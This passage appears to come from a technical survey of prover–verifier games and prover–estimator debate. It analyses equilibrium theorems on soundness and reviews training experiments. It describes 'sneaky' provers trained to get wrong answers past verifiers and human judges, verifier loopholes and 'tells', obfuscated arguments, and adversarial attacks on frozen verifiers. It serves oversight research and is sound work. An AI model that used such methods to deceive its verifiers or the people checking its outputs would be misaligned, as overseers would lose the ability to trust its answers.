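Neither theorem covers a slow verifier with a fast prover, the setup that the advice to let the verifier lead might suggest. For verifier-first play, Anil and colleagues report only local convergence. In the three-message game, a slow verifier can get stuck. Suppose it starts by answering 0.4 to the proof, 0.6 to the blank and 0.1 to the confession. A fast prover always sends the blank. The verifier's answer to the blank drifts down to 0.5 and stays there, and because the prover never sends the proof, the verifier never learns what the proof indicates. The prover would start sending the proof if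 the verifier raised its answer to it above 0.5, but smaller changes have no effect. This is a local Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader, whereas the verifier-first theorem is about global ones.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues extend the theorem to provers that solve problems instead of always arguing for "yes". The prover writes a solution z that ends in an answer, and the verifier gives it a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. The prover is a single model that plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, regardless of the reasoning.

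The verifier's loss is an average over helpful and sneaky solutions, and is zero only if it scores every correct one 1 and every incorrect one 0. The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the score and on whether the solution fits the role (q = 1) or not (q = 0). It has to meet two conditions:

```
r(v₁, 1)  >  r(v₂, 0)      for all scores v₁ and v₂
r(v₁, 1)  >  r(v₂, 1)      whenever v₁ > v₂
```

The prover always prefers a solution that fits its role, and among those it prefers the one with the highest score. Splitting the roles separates shared interest from conflict, because the helpful prover and the verifier both gain when a correct solution gets a high score, while the sneaky prover gains only from the verifier's mistakes.

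Kirchner and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria in this game correspond to completeness and soundness. For one direction, suppose a protocol is complete and sound. The verifier's loss is then zero, and the helpful prover earns the highest possible reward, r(1, 1). The sneaky prover can earn at most r(0, 1), because every incorrect solution scores zero and a correct one would not fit its role.

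In the other direction, the verifier's loss must be zero at any equilibrium. The helpful prover must always be correct, since otherwise it could gain by switching to a correct solution, and zero loss means the verifier accepts its solutions. If any incorrect solution had a positive score, the sneaky prover would submit it, and the loss would not be zero.

The result relaxes several of Anil and colleagues' assumptions. The losses no longer have to be logarithmic, and there can be any number of possible answers. The prover's rewards are finite, which removes the problem with infinite losses. The result still assumes that provers are deterministic and can use any mapping from problems to solutions, that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and that the prover always finds its exact best response. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models are probabilistic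 and can represent only some of these mappings, and that training is not guaranteed to find a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently.

The proof also places no limit on the verifier, so the theorem is less informative about the order of play than it looks. An unlimited verifier can score any pair of helpful and sneaky solutions perfectly, so its loss is zero in every Nash equilibrium too. The rest of the proof requires only that the prover best-responds, as it does in any Nash equilibrium. So every Nash equilibrium of this idealised game is complete and sound, and the verifier gains nothing by committing first.

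Committing first matters again if the verifier must choose from a limited set of rules. As long as the set contains one complete and sound rule, the verifier can secure zero loss by committing to it, and the proof still holds. In simultaneous play, both provers might write in a style that the verifier cannot check, and the verifier would have no reason to adopt a rule that rejects everything they write. This is the coordination problem from the two-player game.

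Kim and Lee prove a similar theorem for a game in which the prover does not choose the answer. A separate model, the solver, has already answered the problem, and a "faithful" translator rewrites its solution for the verifier without changing the answer. A sneaky translator argues for an incorrect answer. When the solver is wrong, both translators are trying to get a wrong answer accepted, and a sound verifier has to reject both. Kim and Lee show that the verifier-leading equilibria are exactly those in which the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the protocol is complete and sound. Their proof also brings the verifier's loss to zero by allowing the verifier to be a perfect classifier.

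## Limits of the verifier-first argument

The theorem of Anil and colleagues assumes that the verifier has access to a perfect rule, meaning one that is deterministic, complete and sound. Hammond and Adam-Day keep the same losses but drop that assumption. They call a protocol valid if its completeness error and soundness error add up to less than 1. The completeness error is the verifier's highest probability of rejecting a true claim, and the soundness error is its highest probability of accepting a false one, whatever the prover does. Their Proposition 7 states that, without a perfect rule, being a verifier-led equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for being valid.

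### A valid protocol that is not an equilibrium

Their counterexample has four claims, numbered 0 to 3, of which the odd ones are true. The prover chooses one of three policies, which send these messages:

| | Claim 0 (false) | Claim 1 (true) | Claim 2 (false) | Claim 3 (true) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Policy 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

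The verifier can mix three rules. Rule 1 accepts messages 1 and 2, rule 2 accepts messages 0 and 1, and rule 3 accepts everything. (A table in the paper has policy 1 sending 1, 0, 1, 0, which contradicts the paper's own formula. The argument needs the formula, which gives the messages above.)

Suppose the verifier uses rule 1 with probability 5/8 and rule 2 with probability 3/8. It then always accepts message 1, and it accepts message 2 with probability 5/8 and message 0 with probability 3/8. If the prover uses policy 1, the verifier always accepts both true claims. No policy makes the verifier accept a false claim with probability above 5/8. The error is 0 on true claims and 5/8 on false ones, so the protocol is valid.

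A valid protocol need not be an equilibrium. In this one, the prover can do better on claim 2 by sending message 2 instead of message 0. If claims 0, 1 and 2 each have probability a, switching from policy 1 to policy 2 lowers the prover's loss from a log(64/9), or 1.96a, to a log(64/15), or 1.45a. The failure to be an equilibrium is fairly harmless, because the soundness error already allows for the prover's best attack, and the verifier's mixture is just as valid after the switch.

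This game does not establish the other half of Proposition 7, that an equilibrium need not be valid, which would matter more. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that when claim 3 is common, the verifier will use rule 3 often enough to make policy 3 attractive to the prover, and that the errors then add up to more than 1. But policies 2 and 3 differ only on claim 3, where policy 2 sends message 1, which every rule accepts. The prover would be willing to use policy 3 only if the verifier always used rule 3, which would give the verifier an infinite loss on false claims. The verifier's best commitment is an even mixture of rules 1 and 2, which is valid, with errors of 0 and 1/2.

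### How average loss sacrifices rare claims

The conclusion is still right, as a different game shows. Here the verifier can mix three rules, P, Q and R, along with the constant rules "always yes" and "always no". The table gives each rule's answer to the most convincing message the prover has, which we can take to be the same message for every rule:

| Claim | Share of inputs | Rule P | Rule Q | Rule R |
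| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common, true | 50% | accept | accept | accept |
| Common, false (first kind) | 24% | reject | accept | reject |
| Common, false (second kind) | 24% | reject | reject | accept |
| Rare, true | 1% | reject | accept | accept |
| Rare, false | 1% | accept | reject | reject |

A verifier that tosses a coin between Q and R accepts every true claim, accepts the common false claims half the time and never accepts the rare false one. Its errors are 0 and 1/2. If it repeats the check with a fresh coin toss each time and accepts only claims that pass ten times in a row, it accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/1,024. It is enough for the two errors to add up to less than 1, because every true claim is then more likely to pass than any false one, and repetition can widen the difference.

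The average logarithmic loss is lowest under a different commitment, in which the verifier uses P 92% of the time and Q and R 4% each. The average loss is then 0.07, compared with 0.33 for the coin toss. But the verifier accepts the rare false claim 92% of the time and the rare true claim 8% of the time, so its errors add up to 1.84. Repetition can't fix this, because any required number of passes that lets the rare true claim through also lets the rare false one through.

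A verifier that minimised its share of wrong answers would be worse still. It would use P alone and be right 98% of the time, but it would get both rare claims wrong every time. If the prover can influence which claims come up in deployment, a rare claim's 1% share in training does not limit how often the verifier will face it.

### Worst-case loss and longer conversations

Hammond and Adam-Day repair the game by changing the losses:

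```
verifier's loss  =  worst error on true claims  +  worst error on false claims
prover's loss    =  worst error on true claims  −  worst error on false claims
```

"Worst" means the highest error probability over all claims of that kind, however rare. The players still agree about true claims and disagree about false ones. In the game above, the verifier's best commitment is now the coin toss between Q and R, with a loss of 1/2.

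Interactive proofs also let the two players exchange several messages, which allows the verifier to check things that no written proof could easily show. Suppose a prover claims that two colas taste different, and the verifier can't tell them apart. The verifier secretly pours one at random and asks which it is. If the colas differ, the prover always answers correctly, and if they are identical, it can only guess. The completeness error is 0 and the soundness error is 1/2, and more rounds reduce the soundness error. The method works because the prover can't predict the verifier's random choice. With many rounds and some tolerance for error, an efficient verifier is no longer limited to NP and can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

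Theorem 8 states that if a valid proof system exists, a pair of strategies is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of this game. The approximation can be loose. The prover's tolerance, for example, is 1 minus the lowest total error that any valid system achieves. In the game with rules P, Q and R, that is 1/2, so the prover's strategy could be almost half a unit of loss away from its best response and still be part of an approximate equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day choose the tolerances so that a pair is an approximate equilibrium exactly when its worst-case errors add up to less than 1, which is the definition of validity.

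The theorem therefore confirms that the new losses measure the right thing. It gives much less information about where training will end up, since a pair with a total error of 0.99 satisfies it just as a perfect pair does. Hammond and Adam-Day note that it remains difficult to minimise a worst-case loss and to find a Stackelberg equilibrium at all.

### An adversary that picks the claims

Training a verifier on examples uses an average over those examples, while computing the true worst case would mean checking every possible claim. Minimising the average sometimes also minimises the worst-case error, and Proposition 9 in the same paper gives two conditions that are together sufficient for this, up to a stated margin. First, for every pair of strategies, the worst error in the sample must be close to the worst error overall. Second, the strategies that minimise the average must also bring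 the worst error in the sample close to its lowest achievable value.

A sample of 300 claims has about a 5% chance of missing a given claim that occurs 1% of the time. More data lowers that chance, which helps with the condition on sampling. It doesn't help with the other condition in the game above, where the average-loss verifier sacrifices the rare claims even when the sample contains them. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the conditions can hold when the error changes smoothly from one input to the next. That smoothness is hard to assume for code, since changing a few characters can turn a correct program into a faulty one.

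One alternative is to add an adversary, a third player that chooses one true claim and one false claim and whose objective is to make the verifier wrong about both. The other players' losses then depend only on those two claims. Against the verifier that uses P 92% of the time, the adversary picks the two rare claims. The verifier's loss is then 1.84, although it gets fewer than 4% of ordinary inputs wrong.

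Proposition 10 shows that this game has the same solutions as the one with worst-case losses if the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last. The adversary must be able to produce any claim and have access to whether it is true. This is realistic for some tasks, such as those involving code, where one can make false claims by inserting bugs into working programs. However, a trained adversary will find only some of the verifier's weak points, so the loss will understate the worst case.

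The adversary's loss is the negative of the verifier's, so the game between them is zero-sum, and a verifier that learns slowly can use its ordinary gradient. But the prover and verifier have the same goal on true claims, so the prover's response generally adds a term that the verifier's ordinary gradient leaves out.

### If no available rule is perfect

Suppose the verifier's best rule is correct on every input except one false claim, for which the prover has a message that fools the verifier. This claim makes up one in a thousand inputs. Half of all inputs are true claims, and the verifier's only other rules are "always yes" and "always no".

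Under the logarithmic loss, the verifier can't use its best rule alone, because being certain and wrong even once incurs an infinite loss. It therefore mixes in "always no" about 0.2% of the time. Its average loss is then only 0.007, compared with 0 for a perfect rule. But it accepts the problematic false claim 99.8% of the time, exactly as often as it accepts true claims, so a small gap in the verifier's abilities has raised the soundness error from 0 to 0.998.

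The lowest possible worst-case loss in this game is 1, which the verifier could also get by rejecting everything. This value reveals the problem, but using the worst-case loss can't solve it because none of the available rules distinguishes the false claim from the true ones. Theorem 8 does not apply to this game because it assumes that a valid system exists.

### If the prover misses its best response

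The proof that a verifier-led equilibrium is sound assumes that the prover finds and uses every loophole. A loophole that the prover never finds adds nothing to the verifier's loss, so the verifier can have zero training loss and a soundness error of 1.

Suppose that one message in a million fools the verifier, and that trying nearby messages doesn't help a prover find it. A prover that tries 10,000 random messages finds such a message about 1% of the time, and one that tries 5 million finds one more than 99% of the time. Soundness against the first prover would therefore be weak evidence of soundness against the second.

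A prover that is bad at proving true claims can also weaken soundness. For example, a strict rule might accept only formal proofs and never accept a false claim, but the prover fails to find a formal proof for 5% of true claims. A looser rule might also accept informal arguments, so that every true claim passes, but the prover can get 4% of false claims accepted. If half of all claims are true, the strict rule gives the wrong answer on 2.5% of all claims and the looser rule on 2%. A verifier that minimises its error rate will therefore commit to the looser rule, even though the strict rule would make no errors if the prover could find a formal proof of every true claim.

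This second problem is easy to overlook because people usually worry that a weak prover's attacks will be too feeble. The problem also means the best rule can change as the prover improves, so a verifier that stops learning early may keep a rule that is looser than necessary.

### If training stops short of an equilibrium

The verifier's logarithmic loss reaches zero only if it gives probability 1 to every correct answer. Networks normally produce probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so training can approach zero loss but not reach it. Suppose the average loss is δ. If a false claim has probability p and the verifier accepts it with probability v, that claim alone contributes −p log(1 − v) to the average, and therefore

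```
v  ≤  1 − e^(−δ/p)
```

For an average loss of 0.001, the bound is:

| How often the false claim occurs | Highest possible chance of acceptance |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.995% |

A small average loss is good evidence about common claims but almost none about rare ones. Even for common claims, the bound covers only the messages the prover sends. If the prover is only close to its best response, there may be better messages it has not tried.

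The same shortfall matters much less with the worst-case loss. A verifier within 0.001 of a perfect score accepts each false claim with a probability of at most 0.001, provided that the worst case covers every claim and the prover's best attack on it. An approximate equilibrium, if one can be found, therefore gives a much stronger guarantee in Hammond and Adam-Day's game than in the original.

### A game in which the prover should lead

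None of these problems is a reason to let the prover lead in the same game, where it would do best by revealing nothing. But that failure is caused by the losses, which the designer chooses. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, uses a prover-led game that is zero-sum and has different payoffs.

The game is meant to solve the obfuscated arguments problem. In earlier forms of debate, one debater splits a question into subclaims and the other picks one to dispute. A dishonest debater can choose subclaims so that both sides know one of them must be false but neither can find it. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime, and splits this into subclaims that it has no factor in one range, no factor in the next, and so on. Fast tests can show that the number is not prime without revealing a factor, so the opponent knows that the argument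 is wrong but can't tell which subclaim is false.

In prover–estimator debate, the opponent only has to say how likely each subclaim is:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability for "yes".
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over the answers to the subclaims. The prover gains if the distribution implies an answer to the original question that differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if the difference goes the other way.
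4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats for that subclaim. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's next set of probabilities.

The prover also receives an initial payment that is larger the more probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer.

Suppose the obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true while also representing that exactly one is false, which is consistent with rejecting the main claim. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and challenges 0.9 as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. The estimator needs a joint distribution to represent that exactly one subclaim is false, because ten independent probabilities of 0.9 would imply a 35% chance that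 all ten are true.

### Why an honest prover can afford to commit

An honest prover needs an argument that does not fall apart when its subclaims are slightly uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If a conclusion rests on a majority of studies and two thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. If it needs every one of ten steps, ρ is 10. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.)

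The payments grow by a factor of ρ from each level to the next, so that lying early to save a little costs the estimator more later. Take ρ = 2, one level of subclaims and a true claim to which the prover correctly answers "yes". An honest estimator gives "yes" a probability of 1, and the prover's only payment is the initial 1/4. Now suppose the estimator says 0.6. The initial payment falls to 0.15, but the prover says that 0.6 is too low and gains it back:

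| The estimator then | Initial payment | Consistency check | Human judgement | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is honest about the subclaims | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 |
| is off by 0.2, to match its earlier 0.6 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Either way, the estimator loses 0.1 by misreporting. Stability matters in the second row because it ensures that an estimator can't shift the conclusion by 0.4 without being off by at least 0.2 on some subclaim.

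With d levels, an honest prover with a stable argument and correct answers to all the subclaims gets at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, regardless of the estimator's computing power, so the prover loses nothing by committing first.

### Why the estimator has to follow

For a dishonest prover, the paper shows that some estimator can hold its average payoff to

```
(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1)   +   a small error η
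```

The proof builds this estimator out of the prover. It starts with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers and looks for a way the prover's strategy could distinguish the estimates from the truth. It then adjusts the probabilities to remove that difference and repeats. A standard bound from online learning limits the number of adjustments, and therefore the number of calls the finished estimator makes to the prover. The construction can start only once the prover's strategy is fixed, because another prover might ask about different subclaims and notice different errors. An estimator that committed first would need probabilities that no prover could distinguish from the truth.

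This proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Each adjustment uses the true answers, which are infeasible to compute, so training would have to find the estimator another way. The bound on the estimator's size also grows like 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step, a factor of 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

In this game, unlike that of Anil and colleagues, the prover chooses which answer to defend, and its payoff is roughly proportional to how often that answer is right. If half the claims are true, a prover that answers at random gets about half as much as one that is always right. An informative prover therefore gains by leading, whereas in the other game it would lose by doing so.

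Because the game is zero-sum, the results on timescale separation also apply to it more directly than to a verifier-led game. A slow prover that uses its ordinary gradient can act as the leader, at least locally, if the estimator stays close to its best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several estimator updates for each prover update, so that the prover learns from debates against a near-best response. A leading verifier would need the reverse, with several prover updates for each of its own.

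The guarantee covers only very close approximations to the equilibrium. If both players are within ε/ρ^(d+1) of their best payoffs, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. For ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 0.01, that margin is about 0.0000024, or 1% of an honest prover's total payoff of about 0.00024.

It is also an average over questions, so a prover that lies about one question in a thousand gives up only about 0.1% of its payoff, and the problem of rare inputs remains. The estimator can also defeat a correct argument that is unstable, as a long mathematical proof may be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

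### A translator for a fixed solver

Kim and Lee keep the verifier as leader, but their faithful translator only has to present a fixed solver's answer in a form that the verifier can check, so the theorem allows the solver to make mistakes. If the solver answers 80% of problems correctly, the verifier at equilibrium accepts the translated versions of those answers and rejects the wrong answers to the other 20%.

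Faithfulness is the most robust part of their theorem. The translator's reward for keeping the solver's answer is higher than its reward for changing it, whatever score the verifier gives. A translator that best-responds is therefore faithful to the solver against any verifier and under any order of play.

Soundness is as delicate here as in the other games. The proof works only if the sneaky translator, which argues for wrong answers, finds an argument that fools the verifier whenever one exists. Kim and Lee make this easier by giving it the correct answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to avoid arguing for that answer by accident.

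When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator is a second source of attacks. Suppose it fools an imperfect verifier on a tenth of the solver's mistakes and always succeeds with correct answers. With a solver that is right 80% of the time, about 2.4% of the accepted answers are then wrong, and they come from the model that people would actually use. (The reward in Kim and Lee's experiments departs from the one in the theorem here, by penalising a faithful translator that makes a wrong answer unusually convincing.)

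The proof allows the verifier to be a perfect classifier, so the order of play makes no difference, as in Kirchner and colleagues' game. If the verifier is more limited and moves first, the theorem still holds if one of its available rules never accepts a wrong answer and accepts some translation of every correct answer the solver gives. The translator must then be able to find an argument that this rule accepts for each of those correct answers, including any that the solver reached by reasoning the verifier can't follow.

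## How provers and verifiers have been trained in practice

For a verifier trained by gradient steps to act as the leader in a game of partly shared interest, the prover should learn much faster than the verifier, and the verifier should follow its total derivative, which includes the prover's response. None of the verifiers in the main experiments followed a total derivative, and in the first experiment the verifier learned faster than the prover, yet some of these verifiers are hard to fool.

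### Two small tasks

Anil and colleagues first trained two small networks on the erasure channel, the game in which the prover can send a proof only when the input is 1 and a confession only when it is 0. The prover chose from 16 messages. Both networks used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0003, and the verifier made five updates per prover update. With the verifier as the intended leader, this gives a timescale ratio τ of about 1/5. Anil and colleagues also tried 1, 10, 20 and 50 verifier updates, and report that five made training more stable and consistent at this learning rate. After roughly 400 iterations, the verifier had learned to accept only the proof.

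Their other task, FindThePlus, uses 10-by-10-pixel images containing either a red or a blue plus sign. The prover argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can process only parts of the image, so it uses the prover's message to decide where to look. The prover learned to send the location of the plus when it was blue, and otherwise the location of the most convincing patch it could find, which the verifier learned to reject.

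Here the players started with one update each per round. Whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 steps in a row, the prover got one more update per round, up to 15 in total. The ratio τ could therefore rise from 1 to 15 during training.

Anil and colleagues say that extra verifier updates keep the verifier from ignoring the prover early in training, and that extra prover updates speed up the last stage, when a nearly robust protocol becomes fully robust. They describe both as helpful but not essential, and they don't report final scores for each ratio they tried.

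### Why freezing the verifier is the right test

High accuracy during training is weak evidence of a sound protocol, because the verifier may have learned to spot a "tell", a quirk of the prover's messages that happens to correlate with the right answer. Suppose the prover sends message 7 exactly when the input is 0. A verifier that rejects message 7 and accepts everything else is always right against this prover, but it will wrongly accept if the prover switches to message 8 on those inputs.

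Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. In one, they went on training the prover against the fixed verifier (for 500 steps on the erasure channel). In the other, they started from the prover's messages and adjusted the messages directly to make the verifier more confident of "yes". They ran the same attacks on a verifier that had trained with a collaborative prover, which always wanted the verifier to give the correct answer. All the verifiers still accepted every true claim. Their precision scores were:

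| Task | Attack | Trained with a prover that argues for "yes" | Trained with a collaborative prover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure channel | more prover training | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Erasure channel | optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | more prover training | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | optimised messages | 0.99 | 0.0 |

(The zeros can't literally be precision, which is the share of accepted claims that are true. A verifier that accepts every true claim has a precision above zero. The paper's captions call the same numbers specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, and that makes sense: the collaboratively trained verifier accepted everything. With equal numbers of true and false claims, its precision would be 0.5.)

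Freezing the verifier and training the prover further tests the verifier-first condition, because the frozen verifier has committed and the training moves the prover towards its best response. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a guide to the shared concepts of game theory and reinforcement learning, also treats frozen weights as the counterpart of a credible commitment. If the verifier still makes no mistakes, no other commitment could lower its loss. Retraining the prover corresponds to the order of play in which the prover commits before seeing the claim, while optimising messages corresponds to the order in which it sees the claim first.

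A verifier that passes the test could still have loopholes. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that there may be false proofs that the verifier would accept but that are hard to find. The perfect scores are also weak evidence that training works reliably. On the erasure channel, the researchers trained until the frozen verifier reached 1.0. On FindThePlus, where the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, they report the best checkpoint from the best of four runs.

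### Why the faster verifier did not make the prover lead

In a zero-sum game, five verifier updates per prover update would make the prover the candidate leader. A prover that leads on the erasure channel sends only blanks, which give the verifier no information, but the prover in the experiment learned to send proofs.

This happened because the prover followed its ordinary gradient, which passes through the verifier's network but treats the verifier's weights as constants. That gradient leaves out how the verifier's next five updates would change its answer to a new message. As in the three-message game, this omission can reverse the prover's incentive, so that it sends more proofs instead of fewer. The prover learned slowly enough for the verifier to stay up to date, but its own updates still didn't account for how the verifier would adapt.

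A slow prover could still lead if it waited for the verifier to adapt before measuring its loss, as the slow decision-makers in strategic classification do. The provers here compare messages judged by the same verifier, without waiting for it to adapt. So do the language models below, which learn by reinforcement learning from the verifier's scores.

A fast verifier may even help at the start, because it learns what the proof means while the prover is still sending every message. The slow verifier in the three-message game got stuck because it never learned this. Later, a fast prover matters more, since only a prover that searches hard will expose the remaining loopholes. The rising ratio in FindThePlus suits both stages.

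### Helpful and sneaky provers on school mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems, including about 100,000 synthetic ones. They split the problems so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same ones. Each round had two phases:

1. They trained the verifier from its initial weights to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions came from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
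2. They then trained the prover, also from its initial weights, by reinforcement learning against the finished verifier, in both its helpful and its sneaky role.

Only the mixture of solutions carried over from one round to the next, so no ratio of learning rates describes the whole process. Within a round, the prover took thousands of steps while the verifier was held fixed, as if the prover learned infinitely fast. Both then started again on new data, rather than the verifier making a small update that the prover could track.

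The verifier's training also treats the solutions as fixed, so its gradient doesn't include how a prover would respond to a new verifier. The verifier trains on that response only in the next round. Keeping the old solutions in the mixture stops it from forgetting how to reject earlier tricks while it learns to reject the latest one.

In the main run, the prover phase ended once the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. That attack succeeded, but a stronger one may have existed, so the verifier may not have faced a best response.

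The size of the verifier mattered a great deal:

| Verifier's pretraining compute, relative to the prover's | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1/10,000 | unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | the sneaky prover struggles more in later rounds |
| equal | accurate provers, poor legibility, no gain in the verifier's robustness |

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a tiny verifier can't check the solutions, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier as large as itself. They can't rule out that these two verifier sizes simply needed different training settings.

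To test robustness, Kirchner and colleagues attacked the verifiers from each round with new provers that played only the sneaky role. This is the frozen-verifier test on a larger scale. Each attack used one of three reward functions, and they counted the training steps it needed to find an exploit. That number generally rose from round to round, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. After the first round, no attack on verifiers with 1/100 of the prover's compute succeeded within 8,000 steps. Verifiers with 1/1,000 of its compute remained exploitable by two of the three attacks until the fifth and last round. These counts measure how much training a particular attacker needs, and Kirchner and colleagues say their attacks are far from complete.

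### What people could check, and what it cost

The verifier in these experiments partly stands in for a human, so Kirchner and colleagues also asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, allowing up to 45 seconds per solution, and collected about 16,000 judgements. When they trained a prover only to get the right answer, it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on such highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

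With prover–verifier training, the contractors judged solutions more accurately and quickly over the rounds. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the initial model, which was much less accurate at mathematics. The study excluded problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round, so the finding may not hold for the hardest problems.

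The contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions, however, fell as the prover's training went on, which suggests that training a prover against a small verifier also makes it better at fooling people. This result comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have distorted it.

Prover–verifier training made solutions more legible, but Kim and Lee report that only about 60% of answers were correct, compared with 80% after training for correctness alone. OpenAI describes the loss as half of the gain from training for correctness. If both descriptions are right, the initial model solved about 40% of the problems.

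The idealised game has no such loss of accuracy, because the helpful prover is always correct at equilibrium. The loss is therefore a sign that training stopped short of the equilibrium, or that these models can't reach it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a likely cause is that the same chain of reasoning has to both find the answer and persuade the verifier. They also note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when solutions were less accurate but more legible, although they know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

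### The reward that fits the theorem did worse

The theorem of Kirchner and colleagues requires any solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than any solution that doesn't. They compared three rewards, where "score" is the verifier's score and s is that score minus the average for the batch:

```
gated:        score  if the solution fits the role,  −2  if it does not
signed:       +s  if it fits the role,  −s  if it does not;  −1  whenever s ≤ 0
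score only:   score, whatever the role
```

The gated reward meets the requirement as long as all scores stay above −2. The signed reward does not, because it gives a helpful prover −1 for a correct solution with a below-average score but only −0.3 for an incorrect solution that scores 0.3 above average. Even so, the signed reward worked best. With the gated reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed did not rise consistently over the rounds.

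Kirchner and colleagues think the gated reward lets the two roles drift into different styles, so the verifier learns to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. With the signed reward, it guessed almost perfectly by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. With the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout. This is the same problem as the "tell" in the smaller experiments. The results support their explanation, although they may not have found the best settings for the gated reward.

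When the prover was rewarded only for its score, the verifier became more robust to attacks that used the same reward. It only sometimes became more robust to attacks that used the other two rewards, and the pilot study found no significant change in how accurately people judged the solutions.

### Graphs and computer code

Hammond and Adam-Day describe how to train a leading verifier with the Stackelberg learning rule of Fiez and colleagues. Hammond and Adam-Day's printed formula lacks a pair of brackets, so the response term has the wrong sign and no learning rate. They also mention LOLA as a substitute that needs less computation. They used none of these methods in their experiments, which they list as a limitation.

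The first task was to decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes had the same structure. Both players trained by reinforcement learning with a learning rate of 0.003, so neither was faster. The verifier's network was limited to two graph-processing layers, compared with the prover's five, and the accuracy it could reach alone was capped.

Verifiers that could question the prover over several rounds learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly, while those using other protocols did not improve. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the task, which lets the verifier pick a random node in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. The verifier can't ask anything in the one-message game of Anil and colleagues. The experiment is good evidence for letting the verifier ask questions, but it does not vary the order of play or the players' relative speed.

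The second task is to decide whether a Python program meets its specification. For each of 4,877 problems, the data include one correct program and one with a subtle bug, typically an edit of about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Over eight rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned each model from scratch on the earlier conversations in which it had earned a reward. Both restarted on the same schedule, so again neither was the faster learner.

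The best protocols raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of that gain may come from a weak baseline, because the lone verifier tended to reject too often, and training only on its own correct verdicts made this worse. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels during training, its accuracy rose considerably, but the effect on the interactive protocols was small and not always positive.

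They also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong all ten times. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and replacing verdicts improved the result for every protocol. However, these runs used the prover from training, which is a milder test than training a new prover to attack a frozen verifier.

### Translating a finished solution

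In February 2026, Kim and Lee tested whether a separate translator avoids the accuracy cost of legibility. They first trained Llama-2-7b-chat to solve grade-school problems, then trained a translator from the same base model to rewrite the solutions for a smaller verifier, Qwen2-1.5B. The accuracies on 1,024 test problems were:

| Model | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
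| Translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The ordinary game kept only about 27% of the solver's gain over the base model, roughly half the share that OpenAI reports. But Kim and Lee's version of that game differed from OpenAI's in several ways. It used much smaller models and a different training algorithm, and they stopped it at the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Its prover also could not reason before writing its proof. They name this as another possible main cause of the loss.

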